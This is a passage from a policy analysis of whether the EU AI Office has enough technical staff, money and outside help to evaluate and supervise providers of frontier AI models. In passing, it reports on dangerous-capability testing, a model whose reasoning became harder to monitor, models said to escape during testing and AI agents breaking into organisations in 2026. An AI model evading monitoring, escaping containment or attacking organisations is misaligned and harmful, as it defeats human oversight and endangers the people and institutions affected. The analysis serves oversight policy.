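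Martino Lena gives an example of what a specialist could learn from the logs. When OpenAI measured the dangerous abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model could have done those tasks. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 100, fails 45 and refuses 25, its score is 55% by OpenAI's method, 40% if refusals are left out and 30% if they count as failures. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but another provider might choose differently, and the two published scores would not be comparable. With the logs, a specialist could recalculate both scores the same way in minutes.

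Logs are less useful if the testers gave the model poor tools or stopped too early, and someone then has to run the model again. The office therefore needs to be able to check any important claim, but it does not need to check all of them. This requirement is weaker than the critics' argument suggests and costs less to meet.

Some disputes would remain even if checking were perfect. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. More testers could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but no measurement could establish that the loss was acceptable. Martino Lena uses the case to argue that extra experts alone would not solve the problem.

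### How much capacity is enough

Politicians have proposed staff numbers without basing them on the work the office has to do. In 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, said that an office of 140 staff would give the Commission "the necessary expertise", according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. Seven months later, Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, called for more than 200 people in the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit alone, based largely on comparisons with other public bodies.

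| Body | Staff | Main work | Power over AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety unit of the AI Office | About 40, most of them technical | Evaluates models and supervises their providers | Can demand documents and access through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | Researches and tests advanced models | Depends on companies' cooperation |
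| Commission's Digital Services Act team | Target of 200 by the end of 2025 | Supervises very large online platforms and search engines | Can demand data and impose fines under a different law |

Voss wrote that the UK institute had five times the EU's capacity, with more than 150 staff compared with about 30. By the later figures in the table, the institute has about six times as many people as the safety unit. But if the unit has between 20 and 40 technical employees, the institute has only two to five times as many technical staff.

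The AI Office and the institute also do different jobs. As Uuk pointed out to Transformer, many of the institute's staff may work entirely on advanced models, with no regulation to enforce. They can choose the most interesting questions and spend months inventing new kinds of test. The AI Office can use methods that the institute publishes, so it may need fewer researchers. But it has to treat providers consistently and defend its results in court, which requires careful documentation and repeated tests.

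The British institute also cannot force a company to give it access to a model. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The Commission could have ordered access to a model covered by the Act, but it would still have needed people able to use that access.

The American equivalent, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a poor comparison for the AI Office. It began by testing models under voluntary agreements and writing guidance, and has never had to enforce a law like the AI Act, as the AI Office does. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, less than a fifth of the AI Office's starting budget and less than a tenth of the UK institute's. Its name now includes "Super Intelligence", and Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that it has been renamed twice but remains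 inside the Commerce Department.

The team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is a closer match because it belongs to the same Commission department and recruits under the same staff rules. Virkkunen's target of 200 suggests that the Commission is willing to plan a large enforcement team when it considers the work important. But much of that team's work concerns illegal content, elections and the protection of children, and experts on these subjects may not know how to test a model's ability to hack.

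The office's work gives a rough minimum for its technical staff. Its safety tender covers five kinds of risk, and two specialists for each would allow work to continue when one was ill or had a conflict of interest. With perhaps ten more people for software, statistics, security and knowledge of how companies train models, the minimum is about 20. The office probably has that many, so it should be able to investigate one difficult case, but it would have more trouble with two at once. If the Commission opened proceedings against both OpenAI and Anthropic, the same two specialists in loss of control would have to work on both.

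Computing power is probably easier to obtain than people. The Commission can demand access to the provider's infrastructure for a closed model, but it would have to host an open-weight model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so the office would need at least two such servers, which is a modest expense for the EU.

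Access to a model may depend on the US government as well as on the company. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) responded to the US administration's decision to restrict non-US users' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is unclear how such a restriction would apply to a regulator. If the US government told a company to deny foreigners access and the Commission told it to give them access, the company would have to disobey one of them, and hiring more specialists at the AI Office would not change that.

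### How far the office's staff would stretch

Voss returned to the subject on a Politico podcast in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations. According to Uuk, the German MEP said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026) reported on 25 September that he also found Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's annual speech inadequate on digital policy. Voss and von der Leyen belong to the same German party, so his criticism was more than routine opposition.

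Two days later, Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang wrote in the New York Times, drawing on more than 20 interviews, that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act and that the AI Office was still building the necessary technical knowledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the scientific panel, told them that "there are no adults in this room", a remark quoted in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026).

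The Commission had answered in June, in Virkkunen's reply to the European Parliament. She mentioned the safety unit's technical staff and support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe, but did not estimate how much work the specialists have to do.

The AI Office's recent staff growth may not help much with its work on models. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) tied the 53 planned posts to the office's new responsibilities, so the new staff will have additional work to do.

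The number of specialists per provider is hard to calculate because the Commission has not published a list of providers with systemic-risk models. Its first information requests reportedly went to more than 30 companies, some of which probably have no such model. The table therefore uses three possible numbers of providers, with the lowest and highest plausible numbers of technical staff in the safety unit.

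| Providers of models with systemic risk | Specialists per provider if the unit has 20 | Specialists per provider if the unit has 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

These averages are low, given that overseeing a single provider may require one expert in biology, another in cyberattacks and a third in loss of control. But they do not show how much work would go undone.

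Suppose 15 providers each release two important models a year, and the office has 30 specialists who each work ten months a year after holidays and training. That gives the office 300 person-months. If two specialists spend a month on each model's documents, reading takes 60 person-months. If investigations, guidance and supervising contractors take half of the remaining 240, then 120 are left for testing.

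A thorough test of one model for one risk might take three specialists four months, or 12 person-months. The office could then carry out ten such tests a year. Testing 30 models for five kinds of risk would require 150 tests, so the office would cover about 7% of them in a year. Covering them all would take 1,800 person-months, the full-time work of 180 specialists.

These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the difference between reading and testing is so large that the conclusion would still hold. The office can read everything but cannot come close to testing it all, and neither could any team the Commission is likely to hire.

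The office may not have to test every combination thoroughly. Many new models are small updates, and a cheap screening test can show that others are far from dangerous. If screening removed 80% of the 150 combinations, the office could thoroughly test a third of the remaining 30. Tax authorities also audit only a small share of returns and rely on penalties to deter cheating by the rest. The comparison is imperfect because a tax authority can recover unpaid tax years later, but fining an AI company would not reverse the harm from an attack on a hospital.

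A more damaging objection is that staffing may not be the main constraint. Euronews treated it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it does not, twice as many specialists could explain the escapes better but would have no more power to act on them. The New York Times also reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not yet decided whether to increase regulation. Voss's complaint about working methods concerns how the Commission acts more than how many people it employs.

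Critics do not appear to have named a case that stalled for lack of specialists, so the shortage is easier to show for the office's future testing than for its work so far. The shortage will matter more if the Commission opens proceedings and has to produce its own evidence.

### Whether contractors and the panel fill the gap

Outside help is substantial when measured in hours. The safety tender pays for the equivalent of about 15 full-time specialists. If each of the panel's 60 members gave two days a month, they would contribute 1,440 days a year, about the same as six or seven full-time employees. The combined total would be equivalent to over 20 full-time staff, compared with perhaps 30 specialists in the safety unit.

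Contractors might complete about seven thorough tests a year. This would usefully raise the total from 10 to 17, but would still cover only 11% of the 150 combinations.

Part-time advisers also have little time for urgent questions. A panel member with two free days a month can spend about one day on a question that the office must answer within two weeks. A full-time employee could spend ten working days on it and might already know the provider's earlier models. The panel is better suited to questions that can wait, such as whether a testing method is sound.

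A different weakness of the contracts is that the Commission wrote the tender in 2025, before the break-ins of summer 2026 made containing agents such an urgent subject. The contracts include evaluations on demand, which leave some room for new problems, but the office has to fit these evaluations into budgets it set earlier.

The office also needs experts to judge what it buys. According to the pseudonymous newsletter *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in April 2026 that federal agencies had trouble recruiting specialists who could evaluate contractors' proposals. Those agencies were buying AI systems rather than tests of them, but a buyer of tests has the same problem. If nobody at the AI Office can recognise a badly designed uplift study, the Commission may pay for one and rely on its results.

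The best reply is that contractors build tools that speed up employees' work, so they do not need to match employees hour for hour. If a new tool cut the work in a thorough test from 12 person-months to 6, the office's own staff could carry out 20 tests a year instead of 10. Those 10 extra tests would be more than the contractors could run themselves.

AI could save the staff more time by reading documents and drafting tests. But Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that greater capacity "may produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions" if an agency's incentives stay the same. The AI Office would also face an unusual conflict of interest, since many of the best tools come from the companies it supervises. For example, it would be unwise to use OpenAI's model to select which of OpenAI's test logs the staff examine more closely.

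### The case for doing less

Some critics worry about too much regulation. A group of companies and researchers complained in the open letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* that inconsistent regulatory decisions had made Europe less competitive and less innovative. Anyone who shares their view might hesitate to give the AI Office 200 investigators, though the letter was not about the office's staff. Virkkunen has acknowledged that the US government also opposes international AI regulation on the grounds that it would hold back innovation.

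In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel suggested a different way for the office to do less. They questioned whether one organisation should promote innovation, ensure safety and enforce rules, since these aims often conflict. They wrote that if the Commission could not recruit outside scientists, the office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research institution. This would narrow the office's mandate without weakening enforcement.

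Even people who want light regulation have a reason to support more technical posts. An official who does not know which test result matters may ask a company for every document, when a specialist might need only three log files. Companies that complain about unpredictable decisions would probably find the specialist easier to deal with, though they could also reasonably expect a larger team to open more cases.

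### More posts and better pay

Hiring more people is the simplest remedy, and it is cheap by industry standards. At the Commission's estimate of about €101,000 per person, 100 more specialists would cost €10.1 million a year. Increasing the staff from 40 to Voss's figure of 200 would cost about €16.2 million a year, or less if the existing staff of the Regulation and Compliance unit are counted.

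Hungary's proposal for EU safety teams inside AI companies would also need many new posts. Putting teams of six, like Apollo Research's at OpenAI, in each of ten companies would take 60 people, more than the whole safety unit. This would cost at least €6 million a year before travel and housing.

Funding more posts does not guarantee that suitable people will apply. A special pay scale could help, but the EU's staff rules set salaries by grade and the Commission cannot rewrite them alone. A supplement of €50,000 for each of 40 specialists would cost €2 million a year. Paying all 40 the $1 million (about €845,000) that a technical employee can earn at a leading AI company would cost about €34 million a year, more than 11 times the average annual cost of the safety tender.

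The smaller supplement looks like better value. It might persuade someone choosing between Brussels and the UK institute, though it would not outbid OpenAI. It would cause resentment if a young engineer earned more than the head of the unit. Longer contracts would avoid that problem and cost little more per year, so the Commission has good reason to try them first.

### Fees on providers

AI companies could pay for their own supervision. Under the DSA, very large platforms pay the Commission an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. If 15 providers shared the €16.2 million cost of Voss's larger team equally, each would pay about €1.1 million a year. That is a small sum for a company that trains advanced models. The fee income also would not depend on yearly negotiations over the EU budget.

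The DSA formula would need to change, however. It limits fees based on net income, so a company with no profit pays nothing, and an AI company can spend enormous sums on computing and serve millions of users while making a loss. A fee based on turnover or training computation would work better, with an exemption for small providers.

A fee for AI providers would need a clear basis in legislation, so it could not relieve a staff shortage quickly. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the fees owed by Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong type of legal act.

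### A separate agency or safety institute

A separate EU agency could keep supervision apart from the Commission's efforts to promote AI, but it would take years to build. For example, the Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2021. The authority started work in 2025 and is due to begin supervising selected financial institutions directly in 2028, with a planned staff of more than 400.

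An agency would not automatically solve the pay problem either, because EU agencies generally use the same staff rules as the Commission. EU law also limits how much discretion the Commission can hand over to an agency, so the Commission might still have to take the most important decisions about providers itself.

A research institute without enforcement powers would be easier to create. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, told Transformer that it could act like "great startups within government" because the British government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU would need to give its own institute the same freedom. An institute with the Commission's hiring procedures would offer few advantages, and it might recruit its first scientists from the AI Office.

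### Pooling specialists with other institutions

National governments could lend the office more experts. One from each of the 27 member states would almost double a technical staff of 30. Their home employers would normally keep paying their salaries, so the cost to the EU budget would be low, but a small country with only a few such experts would find it hard to spare one. The office would also have to keep experts off cases involving AI companies that their own governments support.

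Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Britain would be a particularly useful partner because its institute has more testers, while the Commission has the power to demand access. British scientists could help design a test for the Commission's staff to run. But the Commission could not simply share a provider's confidential documents with the British scientists, so joint work on an actual case would be harder to arrange than on methods.

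A global body is a more distant prospect. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The AI Office cannot plan its staffing around an institution that does not exist and that the United States may refuse to join.

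Some pooling could begin inside the Commission. ChatGPT now falls under the DSA as well as the AI Act, because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the teams enforcing the two laws connect their risk assessments and develop a shared way of rating risks. The DSA team could then pass on evidence of how people misuse ChatGPT, and the AI Office could explain which problems come from the underlying model.

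Standard reporting would also save specialists' time. If the next version of the Code adopted Martino Lena's taxonomy, and the taxonomy covered the treatment of refusals, the office would not have to ask each of 15 companies how it had counted them.
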